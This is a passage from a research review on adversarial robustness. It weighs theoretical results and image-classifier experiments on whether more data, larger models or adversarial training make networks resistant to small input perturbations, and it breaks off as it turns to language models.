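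A numerical example shows why. Suppose each input has 3,072 numbers. Each number averages +1 or −1 in one class and the opposite in the other, with noise that has a standard deviation of 4. The learner uses one labelled example as its estimate of that class's centre, the list of its averages. It multiplies each number in a new input by the matching number in the estimate, adds up the results, and classifies the input by the sign of the total. This crude classifier is wrong only about 0.05% of the time because it combines thousands of weak clues. But its weights are mostly noise, and an attacker can exploit all of them. Shifting each number by about 0.30, less than a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, changes the answer on a typical input. If the learner averages 100 examples instead, the attacker needs a shift of about 1.0. No classifier could withstand more than that, because a shift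 of that size can move both class centres to the same point.

The lower bound holds for every learning method, including adversarial training. From a few examples, even an ideal learner can form only a rough estimate of the class centres. The attacker shifts the two classes by that estimate in opposite directions, which makes them indistinguishable given what the learner knows. Any classifier is then right only half the time.

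With enough data, simple averaging becomes robust in this model without any search for attacks. This is the strongest support for scale that any of these theorems provides. But the amount of data required depends on the problem. Schmidt and colleagues also studied inputs made up only of +1s and −1s. Rounding every number to the nearer of the two undoes any shift smaller than 1, and a classifier that includes this step is robust after one training example. A similar step helped considerably on MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

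Adversarial training on real images seems to be short of data. Schmidt and colleagues found that an adversarially trained network could fit the CIFAR-10 training images even under attack, but classified only 47% of attacked test images correctly. On SVHN, a much larger collection of photographed house numbers, ordinary accuracy levelled off long before robust accuracy did as training images were added.

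The extra data needn't have labels. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) uses the same bell-shaped clouds to analyse self-training, in which a first classifier labels new inputs and a second one learns from those labels. The first classifier needs only enough labelled examples to be reasonably accurate. Its guesses are right often enough that averaging over many unlabelled inputs shows where the centres are, and the second classifier becomes robust, again without anyone having to search for attacks.

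The same team then tried this on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 extra unlabelled images. One network learned from them by standard training and another by a form of adversarial training, and the attacks kept to the usual limit for CIFAR-10:

| Training on the enlarged dataset | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under the strongest attack tried |
|---|---|---|
| Standard self-training | 96.4% | 0% |
| Robust self-training | 89.7% | 62.5% |

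The best earlier adversarially trained network in the comparison had reached 57.4%. The additional images made adversarial training work better, but gave no robustness without it. A tenfold increase in data is modest by current standards, so standard training might still produce robustness with more. But the result shows that we can infer little about deep networks from the theorem about averaging. Averaging converges to a single answer, while a deep network can fit the same images in many different ways, many of them fragile.

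### Which solution training finds

A training method's implicit bias is its tendency to favour some solutions over others. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, found a setting in which this bias, which proponents of scale are counting on for robustness, reliably favours fragile networks.

The networks have two layers, and each neuron outputs zero until its input passes a threshold. The data consists of points of length √d that are nearly at right angles to one another. A robust network for such data is easy to build by giving each training example its own neuron, with a threshold high enough that the neuron outputs zero for all the other examples. Changing the network's answer then requires shifting the input by a distance proportional to √d, which is the best possible scaling.

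Standard training doesn't end at the robust network. Earlier work had shown that, with the usual loss functions and in the limit of very small steps, training moves towards networks that fit every example by a fixed margin while keeping the weights small. Networks with high thresholds need larger weights to reach the same margin. In an example from the paper, halving each neuron's weights and setting its threshold to zero leaves every training score unchanged, so training would favour this second network over the robust one. In the second network, however, every example sits exactly on the threshold of every neuron except the one it activates, so a small shift towards the opposite class switches on half the network at once. That shift has length 2.83 regardless of the number of dimensions, whereas in 10,000 dimensions the robust network can withstand any shift shorter than 50.

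Vardi and colleagues proved that training produces fragile networks like this at any width. In experiments, networks with 100 to 8,000 neurons were almost equally easy to fool. The proof is the most direct theoretical evidence against relying on size, because robust networks existed and adding neurons didn't help training find them.

However, the theorem applies only to two-layer networks and only when a limited number of examples lie exactly on the margin. The experiments used random labels, so the networks had nothing to learn except the training set. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei et al., 2023) instead studies data that forms well-separated clusters, on which networks do learn to classify new inputs correctly. Training still produced fragile networks when much more robust ones existed.

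A different architecture can reverse the bias. *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (Min and Vidal, 2024) considers classes that each contain several distinct subclasses, as "dog" contains breeds. An ordinary two-layer network learns only the average of each class. That is enough for accuracy, but each subclass matches the average only weakly, so a small shift towards the other class can change the prediction. With K subclasses in total, a shift of about 1/√K is enough, or 0.1 for 100 subclasses. Min and Vidal changed the neurons to respond much less to inputs that point in a different direction from their weights. These neurons tend to learn the individual subclasses, and the resulting classifier withstands shifts of up to about 0.71, however many subclasses there are.

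They proved these figures for idealised classifiers. It is partly a conjecture that training finds those classifiers, though their experiments support it. Shallow networks with the new neurons were also much more robust on real data. Standard training can therefore produce robustness without a search for attacks, at least in small networks. The improvement came from a change in the network's design, and nothing in the result suggests that enlarging the original network would have had the same effect.

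Standard training may produce adversarial examples even when it starts from a perfect boundary. Gilmer and colleagues started the ellipsoid network from a boundary with no errors on either sphere and continued standard training. The average loss kept falling because the network could still become more confident on typical points. But the worst-case loss rose sharply, and after 1,000 steps the network had adversarial examples.

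### A limit on adversarial training

Adversarial training has theoretical problems of its own. The relevant result uses the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a family of classifiers is by the largest number of points the family can label in every possible way. If the VC dimension is finite, a learner with enough ordinary data can do nearly as well as the best classifier in the family just by picking one that makes few training errors. In *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) asked whether the same is true under attack.

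"VC Classes Are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly" (Montasser et al., 2019) constructs a family of classifiers that no learner restricted to picking one of its members can robustly learn. The family has a VC dimension of at most 1, so it is about as simple as a family can be. Every classifier in it has weak spots near some of the data points. The learner can choose one that is safe near the points it has seen, but it can't tell whether that classifier has weak spots near the others. More data doesn't solve this, because the family contains versions of the problem with any number of points. Adversarial training approximates this kind of learner, since it looks for the member with the lowest loss on attacked training examples.

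Robust learning is still possible for every family of classifiers with a finite VC dimension, if the learner may return a classifier from outside the family, such as a majority vote among several members. According to Montasser's thesis, *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023), this sometimes requires a number of examples exponential in the VC dimension.

None of this supports dropping adversarial training, because standard training also picks a single member of the family, and does so without using the attacks. It could be an argument for larger models, since a vote among several networks is itself a larger network. A developer whose adversarial training stalls might therefore do better with a larger family, though that family could have the same defect.

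### What the theorems leave out

Nearly all these results measure an attack by how far it moves an input, which makes sense for pixels but hardly does for text. Inserting "not" into an instruction is a tiny change that should alter the model's behaviour, while a jailbreak may rewrite the whole prompt without changing what the user is asking for. Applying the law of robustness to a chatbot requires choosing a way to measure distance between prompts, and no obvious choice treats both cases correctly.

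The law also applies only to models that fit the noise in their training data. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a developer could avoid it by stopping training once the loss reaches the noise level. Von Berg and colleagues believe the theory is relevant to large language models because these have enough capacity to bring their training loss close to zero. But a model that sees most of its text only once may never memorise it, even with the capacity to do so.

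The simple distributions also lack much of what makes photographs difficult, such as patterns that predict the label on ordinary images but an attacker can easily reverse. The theorems mostly leave constant factors unspecified, so a developer needs measured scaling laws to estimate how many parameters or images a given level of robustness will take.

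## Large image models trained without attacks

Image classification allows the cleanest measurements of robustness, because researchers largely agree on what the attacker may change and can use the model's gradient to find strong attacks. Work on images has also produced a well-tested explanation of why standard training leaves models fragile. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that photographs contain faint patterns that predict the label well but can be reversed by a tiny change to the pixels. Standard training rewards anything that lowers the average loss, so a network learns these patterns along with visible features such as ears and tails. If that is right, collecting more photographs may not help much, because the patterns predict the label in the new photographs too.

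### Faint patterns that predict the label

A feature, in this account, is any number f(x) that a network can compute from an image, rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every image:

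$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\; y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

Suppose ear shape and a faint texture both average +0.8 for cats and −0.8 for dogs. An attacker limited to slight pixel changes might move a cat's ear-shape feature by 0.2, to 0.6, which still points to "cat". The texture feature sums thousands of tiny pixel differences, so the same attacker might move it by 2, to −1.2, which points to "dog". Standard training doesn't favor ear shape over texture, because both are equally useful for classifying unaltered images. Ilyas and colleagues call patterns like the texture non-robust features.

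To find out whether real photographs contain such features, the team built a training set that looks mislabelled. They took each CIFAR-10 image, picked a target class at random, and altered the pixels until a standard classifier put the image in that class. The overall change was no larger than shifting every value by about 2 brightness steps. They then gave the image the target's label, so a picture of a dog might be labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these images correctly classified 63.3% of ordinary test images, compared with 10% for random guessing.

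In a stricter version, the target was always the next class in the list, so every dog image was labelled "frog". Training therefore paired visible shapes with the wrong label, but the network still classified 43.7% of ordinary test images correctly. It gave the wrong label that had been paired with the visible shapes only 16.2% of the time. Faint patterns can therefore support fairly good classification by themselves, and a network may rely on them even when visible ones are available.

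The team's other dataset was meant to contain only robust features. For each original image, they took an unrelated picture, adjusted it until an adversarially trained network responded to both images the same way, and gave it the original's label. They then trained a network on the adjusted pictures using standard training and attacked it. In the table, the attacker's limit is the maximum straight-line distance between the original and altered images, with brightness measured from 0 to 1.

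| Training on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on ordinary images | Under attack, limit 0.25 | Under attack, limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Standard, rebuilt images | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |

Standard training can thus produce some robustness with the right data, which gives weak support to the idea that better data could replace adversarial training. But the network trained on rebuilt images was far less robust than the adversarially trained one, and rebuilding the images required an adversarially trained network.

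### Disputes over the explanation

If adversarial examples came only from flaws such as overfitting to a limited training set, more data might eliminate them. Preetum Nakkiran, one of several researchers who commented on the paper, showed that some adversarial examples do seem to come from such flaws. He constructed perturbations that fooled one network but did not transfer to others, and new classifiers could learn nothing useful from them. The original team accepted this in Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), *Discussion and Author Responses*. They said they had never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features, only that enough do for networks to remain fragile once the flaws are gone.

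Another commenter, Gabriel Goh, found that the randomly labelled dataset lets a little information about robust features leak into the perturbations, which could account for part of the 63.3%. Engstrom and colleagues replied that the next-class dataset rules this out, since its robust features point to the wrong label. That seems a good answer, and it makes the lower figure of 43.7% more convincing than the 63.3%.

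In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) questioned whether the faint patterns known as non-robust features carry real information about the images. They trained networks on pictures designed to contain only these features, using both ordinary labelled training and methods that learn without labels, such as filling in hidden parts of a picture. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, a network trained with labels reached 64.5% of the accuracy that the original images gave, but only 7.4% with contrastive learning, which teaches a network to recognise altered copies of the same picture. Pictures containing robust features gave 88.0% with labels and 77.5% with contrastive learning. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one training method.

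Networks trained by methods that don't reward the shortcuts had almost no robustness either, even on rebuilt images of the robust kind. Networks trained on the rebuilt images also did worse under AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. Those trained by the standard method had at most 18.9% accuracy at the 0.5 limit.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) offers a newer explanation, which places the problem inside the network. It starts from the idea that networks represent more features than they have neurons. Features must then share neurons, which is called superposition, so activating one feature slightly activates others. Ordinary inputs activate few features at once, so the interference is small. An attacker can nudge many features together so that their interference adds up, much as thousands of small pixel shifts did in the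 linear cat-and-dog example.

Gorton and Lewis tested this theory on toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. Increasing superposition generally made the networks easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In ResNet18, an ordinary image network, they could test only the effect of adversarial training, and had to measure superposition indirectly. The results fit the theory, but they don't show that superposition is the main reason real networks are easy to attack.

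This account makes it more plausible that scaling helps, because a wider network has more neurons to share among its features. But a larger network trained on more data will probably also learn more features, since each one lowers the average loss a little. The features become less crowded only if the number of neurons grows faster than the number of features, and standard training does nothing to make that happen.

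### Thirty-six models and six kinds of altered image

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 image models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They measured each model's attack success rate, the share of images it classified correctly at first but got wrong after they were altered, and averaged it over six categories of alteration. A tenfold increase in training data was associated with a fall of 3.2 percentage points in this rate, and a tenfold increase in parameters with a fall of 13.4 points.

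Taken alone, the result for data implies that going from the smallest training set to the largest, an 18,000-fold increase, lowers the success rate from about 36% to 23%. This probably overstates the effect of data, because models trained on more images also tended to be larger. When the researchers fitted both factors together, a tenfold increase in data lowered the success rate by only 0.46 points, while a tenfold increase in parameters still lowered it by 12.5. By this estimate, the 18,000-fold increase in data lowers the success rate by about 2 points.

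For this sort of robustness, the figures support Branwen's emphasis on parameters. They come from existing models that also differ in design and data quality, so they can't isolate the effect of size. Attacks succeeded least often, at 10.3%, against DINOv2-G, which was trained on 142 million carefully selected images. The best models trained on about 155 times as many images from the web did slightly worse.

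The alterations were much weaker than the attacks in the table above. They were random colour changes, two families of semi-transparent geometric masks, pasted-in objects, standard corruptions such as blur and noise, and artistic renditions of the same kinds of object. The attacker had no access to a model's parameters or gradients, and there was no limit on how visible a change could be. Zimmerli and colleagues leave gradient-based attacks to future work.

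A model could improve steadily on masks and blur without becoming any harder to attack, as with random noise in the linear example. The fitted line for model size would reach a success rate of zero at about 35 billion parameters, but the largest model tested had 2.9 billion, so extending the line that far would be unwise even for masks.

Zimmerli and colleagues also trained ResNet50, an older network with 26 million parameters, for three more passes through ImageNet with masks on half of the images. It came about as close to human performance on masked pictures as DINOv2-B, a model more than three times its size. The protection carried over to masks of other shapes but not of other colours. This was not full adversarial training, because the researchers didn't keep searching for masks that fooled the network as it trained. The result suggests that training on a known failure can fix it with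 much less compute than scaling up, though the fix is narrow.

### Natural shifts and deliberate attacks

The strongest evidence that more data helps concerns natural distribution shifts, such as photographs of the same objects in unfamiliar surroundings. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. Models that are more accurate on ordinary images are usually more accurate on shifted ones too, so the paper used standard models to predict shifted accuracy from ordinary accuracy. It counted only accuracy above this prediction as "effective robustness".

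Most techniques for improving robustness produced no surplus on natural shifts. Only training on larger and more varied datasets helped on several of them, and the gains were modest. Networks trained on a billion Instagram images beat the prediction by about 1.5 percentage points on shifted datasets, and one trained on 300 million images from a Google collection beat it by 1.1. Another network trained on the same Google collection fell 0.2 points short, so data volume alone didn't guarantee a gain. CLIP came later and did much better in the plots Barak cited.

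In the same plots, adversarially trained classifiers did far better under deliberate attack. In the CIFAR-10 figures from Ilyas and colleagues, accuracy at the 0.5 limit was 70.9% with adversarial training and 0.0% with standard training.

Adversarial training is in turn a poor substitute for data. Taori and colleagues found that robustness to artificial changes often gave models little or no robustness to natural shifts. One exception involved short runs of video frames that look alike to people, where the test scored each model on the frame it handled worst. Adversarially trained models exceeded their predicted accuracy by an average of 6.7 points on one such dataset and 4.9 on another. But because they started from lower accuracy, they still classified fewer of these frames correctly than comparable standard models. A developer who wants robustness to both attacks and natural shifts can't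 rely on data or adversarial training alone.

### Seeing shapes as people do

Large models have also become more like people in recognizing objects by shape rather than texture. Researchers test this with pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Shape bias is the share of answers that match the shape, out of all answers that match either the shape or the texture. People score 96%, and most image models score between 20% and 30%. In *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023), a 22-billion-parameter model trained on about 4 billion images scored 87%, the highest of any image model at the time. A version of it correctly classified 83.7% of images with added noise, blur and similar damage, compared with 70.1% for a much smaller model.

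These results are good evidence that scale can make image models more human-like, but it doesn't always do so. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) examined models that combine vision with a language model and found no clear relation between shape bias and the size of the language model. The largest models did not have the highest shape bias.

Even a perfect shape bias would not make a model robust. The test shows which of two plainly visible cues wins on pictures that nobody has optimised against the model, and an attacker can use patterns that are neither shape nor texture in any visible sense. Consider a model that adds up three things:

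- 2 points for a cat's shape, or −2 for a dog's
- 1 point for a cat's fur, or −1 for a dog's
- a weighted sum of all 3,072 pixel values, with weights of size 0.04, which comes out close to zero on ordinary images

A positive total means "cat". Shape always outweighs texture, so the model has a shape bias of 100%. But an attacker who shifts every value by 8/255 in the worst direction changes the weighted sum by 3,072 × 0.04 × 8/255, or about 3.9. That exceeds the combined effect of shape and texture, so the model labels a picture of a cat with a cat's fur "dog". Random noise of the same size typically changes the total by only 0.07, so the model would also do well on noisy images.

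### How much of image space counts as a cat

The contrast with human vision is much starker across all the images a network would classify as a cat than across photographs alone. Salvatore and colleagues call this set the network's perceptual manifold for the class. It contains every possible image, including meaningless ones, that the network assigns to the class with more than 90% confidence. They sample it by starting from random noise and following the gradient towards "cat" until the network's confidence passes that threshold. For standard networks, the result still looks like noise.

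They then measure in how many directions the samples vary. One measure is the participation ratio, calculated from the variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on along the samples' principal directions:

$$d_{\mathrm{PR}} = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 10. If they vary in only two directions, with variances of 9 and 1, the ratio is 100/82, or about 1.2, because 90% of the variance lies in one direction.

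CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 dimensions. Measured by participation ratio, a standard network's perceptual manifolds had about 3,060 dimensions, while natural photographs of one class had about 10. A second measure, based on the distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for photographs. On ImageNet, where images have 150,528 dimensions, the manifolds of a standard ResNet-50 with 0% robust accuracy had more than 130,000, compared with about 20 for photographs.

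Salvatore and colleagues think this causes adversarial examples, because a set that extends in nearly every direction passes close to every image. A simplified version of their calculation treats the set as a flat slice through a random point. The expected squared distance from a random image to a d-dimensional slice of a D-dimensional space is (D − d)/6. For CIFAR-10, that is about 510 if the slice has 10 dimensions, but only 2 if it has 3,060. An attacker who can shift each value by 8/255 can cover a squared distance of at most about 3, which may be enough to reach the 3,060-dimensional slice but is far too little to reach the 10-dimensional one.

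CLIP provides a rough test of whether much more training data shrinks these sets. Zimmerli and colleagues list its original training set at 400 million images, over 300 times the size of ImageNet. CLIP scores how well an image matches a piece of text, so the researchers looked for images that scored very high for descriptions such as "a photo of a bedroom". The participation ratio exceeded 135,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs. A string of random letters gave much the same result, and the samples for both kinds of text looked like noise.

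The comparison isn't perfect. The researchers required a match score of 0.6, but natural photographs typically score only about 0.3 against a simple description. Most real photographs of bedrooms would therefore fall outside CLIP's perceptual manifold for "bedroom". The result shows that CLIP scores a vast range of meaningless images higher than ordinary photographs. It doesn't show how easily an attacker can change CLIP's answer on a real photograph, which robust accuracy would measure.

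Salvatore and colleagues also compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks from a public leaderboard, where the best entries use forms of adversarial training. The networks' robust accuracy ranged from 0% to over 70%. More robust networks had perceptual manifolds with fewer dimensions, although nobody had trained them for this. The most robust ones had an average participation ratio of about 250, still about 25 times that of photographs. One network with 71% robust accuracy had ratios between 80 and 140 for deer, dogs and horses, and some of its samples for these classes were recognisable as those animals.

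The correlation doesn't prove that high dimension causes fragility, because adversarial training might reduce both independently. Robust networks are also less confident, usually assigning 60% to 70% probability to their correct answers on test images, while standard networks often assign 95% or more. A fixed 90% threshold is therefore stricter for robust networks, and may select a smaller and more uniform set of images for that reason alone.

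The sampling method may also strengthen the correlation. Samples start as random noise, which varies in all 3,072 directions. A small change to the noise is enough for a fragile network to classify it as a cat with high confidence, so the samples stay close to their starting points and keep nearly all of that variation. Samples from a robust network have to change more, which leaves more room for them to become alike. A high measured dimension may therefore partly be another sign that small changes to the input have large effects on the network's output.

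A direct test would train networks to have smaller perceptual manifolds without showing them any attacks, then check whether their robust accuracy rises. To test the effect of scale, one would compare standard networks that differ only in size or training data, measuring the manifold dimension and robust accuracy of each. If the dimension stayed near its maximum as the networks grew, that would be evidence against scale producing robustness, whether smaller manifolds cause robustness or result from it.

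## Adversarial training of image models at larger scale

In Carmon and colleagues' experiments, extra images helped only the network that was also trained adversarially. A developer who keeps using adversarial training might therefore hope to gain the remaining robustness by scaling up.

### What more computation buys on CIFAR-10

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, adversarially trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10. They varied the network's size from 36 million to 266 million parameters, along with the number of attack steps, the length of training and the loss function. Some of the networks also got a million synthetic images. The team then took the most robust network at each level of training computation, as measured by AutoAttack, and fitted a curve:

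$$\text{robust accuracy} = C \times (\text{computation})^{0.01}$$

With an exponent that small, ten times the computation multiplies robust accuracy by 1.023, which raises a network from 60% to about 61.4%. Getting from 60% to 70% would take around five million times the computation. This estimate is very sensitive to rounding, and an exponent of 0.015 would lower it to about 30,000 times, but both amounts are impractical.

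The curve may be too pessimistic, because the extra computation went mostly into larger networks, stronger attacks and more passes over the same images. Synthetic data was one of the three best predictors of robust accuracy, along with the loss function and the number of parameters, but no network had more than a million synthetic images. A shortage of data could therefore explain some of the apparently poor return on computation.

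In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) scaled up the data as well. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images, and showed each image to the network only once, with rare exceptions. They also varied image quality, measured by FID, a score for how much a set of generated images differs statistically from real ones. A perfect set scores 0, and theirs ranged from 1.65 to 35.54. Because every training image went through ten attack steps, each update took about nine times as much compute as in standard training.

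For perfect synthetic images, the fitted law is

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{B}{D^{0.23}} + E$$

where L is a test loss that combines performance on ordinary and attacked images, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and A, B and E are constants. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the dataset grows, but E stays however large both become. Worse images raise E and leave less to gain from adding more of them.

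Halving the first term takes about 18 times as many parameters, and halving the second takes about 20 times as many images. Training computation is proportional to the number of parameters times the number of images, so halving the avoidable part of the loss takes about 370 times as much computation.

With good synthetic images, the most compute-efficient way to gain robustness was to increase parameters and data at about the same rate. The law of robustness suggested that parameters should grow faster than data, but it applies to networks that fit the noise in their training data, which is hard to do when training uses each image only once.

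The fitted law implied that the previous record-holder, with 267 million parameters and 70.69% robust accuracy, was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a 79-million-parameter network on more images, and reached 71.59%. The best published figure at the time was 71.07%, from a modified design. Their largest run, with 366 million parameters and 300 million distinct synthetic images, reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.68% on ordinary images.

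Scaling up adversarial training much further looks hopeless. The record run used somewhat more than 10²¹ operations, and by the fitted law, ten times as many would add only two or three percentage points. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024, even assuming perfect synthetic images. By their formula, a run of that size would train a network with a few trillion parameters on tens of trillions of images 32 pixels wide.

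With perfect images and unlimited computation, the loss would still only fall to E, which means a robust accuracy of about 90%. With the best synthetic images the researchers had, the ceiling would be about 84%. Both figures are long extrapolations from networks that never got much beyond 74%, and a second formula fitted to the same experiments puts the ceiling for perfect images closer to 87%. The prediction of slow progress is therefore more reliable than the exact ceiling.

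### Attacked images that no longer show their class

Bartoldson and colleagues investigated whether the ceiling below 100% came from a weakness in the networks or a flaw in the test. They examined the 2,629 test images, out of 10,000, that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 labelled each attacked image and rated their confidence as low or high. The three people labelled about 64% of the images correctly on average. If they had also got the other 7,371 right, their average score would have been 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

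The team counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four labellers named the original class, or if one did so with high confidence. This left 1,902 valid images and 727 invalid ones. For 39% of the invalid images, most labellers chose the same wrong class as the network, because the attack had produced a recognisable object of that class. The rest showed no clear object. Invalid images make up 7.3% of the whole test set; the note on CIFAR-100 had reported such images without counting them.

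About 7.3 points of the network's 26.3-percentage-point shortfall therefore come from invalid test images, and the other 19 come from its errors on valid ones. With the invalid images removed, the network scored 79.49% and people scored an estimated 96.46%.

The split probably makes the network look more robust than it is. AutoAttack may have made a horse unrecognisable when a weaker change would have fooled the network and left the horse recognisable. Dropping the image from the test hides that failure. A better test would look for the most damaging change that leaves the original class recognisable, and Bartoldson and colleagues call for attacks of this kind. They are hard to build because nobody has a formula for "still looks like a horse", whereas a rule that no pixel value moves by more than 8 steps is easy to enforce.

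The paper acknowledges that three labellers from the team that built the network are also a weak basis for a human standard. The human score may match the predicted ceiling partly by luck, because the attack targeted one network, and attacking another would have produced different images and a different human score. The paper cites evidence that attacks on more robust networks fool people more often. If so, a growing share of the remaining failures will be invalid as networks improve, and the last few points on this benchmark won't be worth pursuing.

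The ceiling therefore doesn't show that adversarial training has reached a fundamental limit. No amount of scale can fix the invalid images, because they are a flaw in the test. Scale might fix much of the remaining fragility, but with current methods that would take an infeasible amount of compute.

### A billion training images

The outlook is better on larger photographs than on CIFAR-10's small images. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) used a method they called AdvXL to adversarially train networks with up to a billion parameters on more than a billion web images. Web images come with captions instead of class labels, so the team trained each network to match an attacked image to its caption, using a fixed text model.

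They saved computation by doing most of the training on shrunken images with a weak attack of one or two steps. A much shorter second stage used full-size images and three steps. Mądry and colleagues had found that training against a single-step attack gave no protection against stronger ones, but here the second stage made up for this weakness. In one comparison, a network trained only on small images with one-step attacks classified 39.3% of images correctly under a 20-step attack, and the second stage raised this to 52.5%.

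The table shows some of the steps in scaling up. ViT-L and ViT-H are vision transformers, and ViT-H is the larger. The attacker may change each pixel value by up to 4/255, half the usual limit for CIFAR-10.

| Network | Training images | Relative computation | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under a 20-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L | ImageNet, 1.3 million | 1 | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| ViT-H | ImageNet, 1.3 million | 3.4 | 76.5% | 54.9% |
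| ViT-L | plus ImageNet-21K, 13 million | 1 | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-H | plus ImageNet-21K, 13 million | 4.8 | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| ViT-H | plus DataComp-1B, 1.3 billion | 23 | 83.3% | 68.2% |

When trained on ImageNet alone, the larger network took more than three times as much computation to train as the smaller one and was only 0.2 points more robust. Training the smaller network on ten times as many different images made it 1.4 points more robust with no extra computation. The big improvements came from increasing the network size, dataset size and length of training together, and Wang and colleagues saw no sign that these gains were levelling off.

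Their billion-parameter network used about 12 times the computation of the previous best and raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 59.6% to 71.0%. Extrapolating with Debenedetti and colleagues' exponent gives about 61%. The comparison is rough because that exponent came from a different dataset and a larger attack limit, but the gap is large enough to suggest that their pessimism applies to adding computation without new data.

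The network also did better against two kinds of attack it had not trained on. One limited the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, and the other limited the sum of all the changes, so both let the attacker concentrate the changes on fewer pixels. Compared with the best earlier networks trained against the same attack as this one, accuracy rose from 56.2% to 70.4% on the first kind and from 33.8% to 46.7% on the second. This is good evidence that scale improves robustness transfer, the protection that carries over to new attacks.

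But both kinds are still small changes to pixel values, and protection against them does not always carry over to other changes. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues added heavy fog to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. A standard network classified 74.4% of them correctly, while three adversarially trained networks classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. Adversarial training does help on average across many types of corruption. These were also small networks from 2019 and 2020, so a much larger one might classify foggy images more accurately.

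### Have the forecasts held?

RobustBench, the public leaderboard for this research, ranks 98 defended networks and one standard network on CIFAR-10. Mądry and colleagues' 2018 network now has a robust accuracy of 44.04%. Bartoldson and colleagues' network, at 73.71%, was still first in April 2026, almost two years after publication.

MeanSparse adds an operation that filters out small variations inside an already trained network. The version built on Bartoldson and colleagues' network scored 75.28% under AutoAttack and seemed to beat the original network. An adaptive attack then cut its score to 73.10%, below that of the original. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still gives 75.28% as the robust accuracy of the best CIFAR-10 model.

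The stalled record fits the forecast that scaling would bring little more on CIFAR-10, but it is a weak test of that forecast. No entry on the list used more than the 300 million synthetic images of the record run, so none tried the ten- or hundredfold increase needed to test the predicted curve. All the entries date from 2024 or earlier, and researchers may have moved on. RobustBench also excludes defences that rely on randomness or run an optimisation when they classify an image, because these often make gradient attacks harder without making the model more robust.

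The ImageNet leaderboard is a poor guide to the best published result. In May 2026, the highest entry in Croce and colleagues' model tables was 59.68%, and AdvXL's 71.0% was missing. A reader who relied on the tables alone would conclude that ImageNet robustness had barely improved since early 2023.

Newer measurements support the finding that size alone does little. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports results for adversarially trained vision transformers at several attack strengths. Under the weakest 20-step attack, a network with 22 million parameters reached 52.1% accuracy, and one with 304 million, about 14 times as many, reached 54.7%. Two strengths higher, the larger network did no better than the smaller one, scoring 22.2% compared with 22.5%.

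Adversarial training still lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Bunzel compared the networks on RobustBench with standard ones of the same or a similar design and found that the RobustBench networks were less accurate by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks were 5.9 points behind the best standard network of any design, and the ten most robust on ImageNet were 13.1 points behind. Scale appears to reduce this loss. AdvXL's largest network classified 83.9% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, five points more than the previous record-holder for robustness, although the best standard network reached 91.0%.

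Some of the remaining fragility shows up even when people decide what each image contains, which avoids the problem of invalid images. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* used an image generator to make pictures that two robust networks disagreed about, then tested 17 RobustBench networks that had not been used to make them. On average, these networks agreed with a participant's choice between two classes 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The pictures had no original labels that an attack could make wrong, so invalid images can't explain the gap.

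## Controlled scaling experiments on language models

For image models, scale improved robustness mainly when combined with adversarial training. Testing whether the same is true for text requires language models that differ in little but size, attacked after standard training and again after adversarial training. Howe and colleagues ran the first large public experiment of this kind.

### Similar models of many sizes

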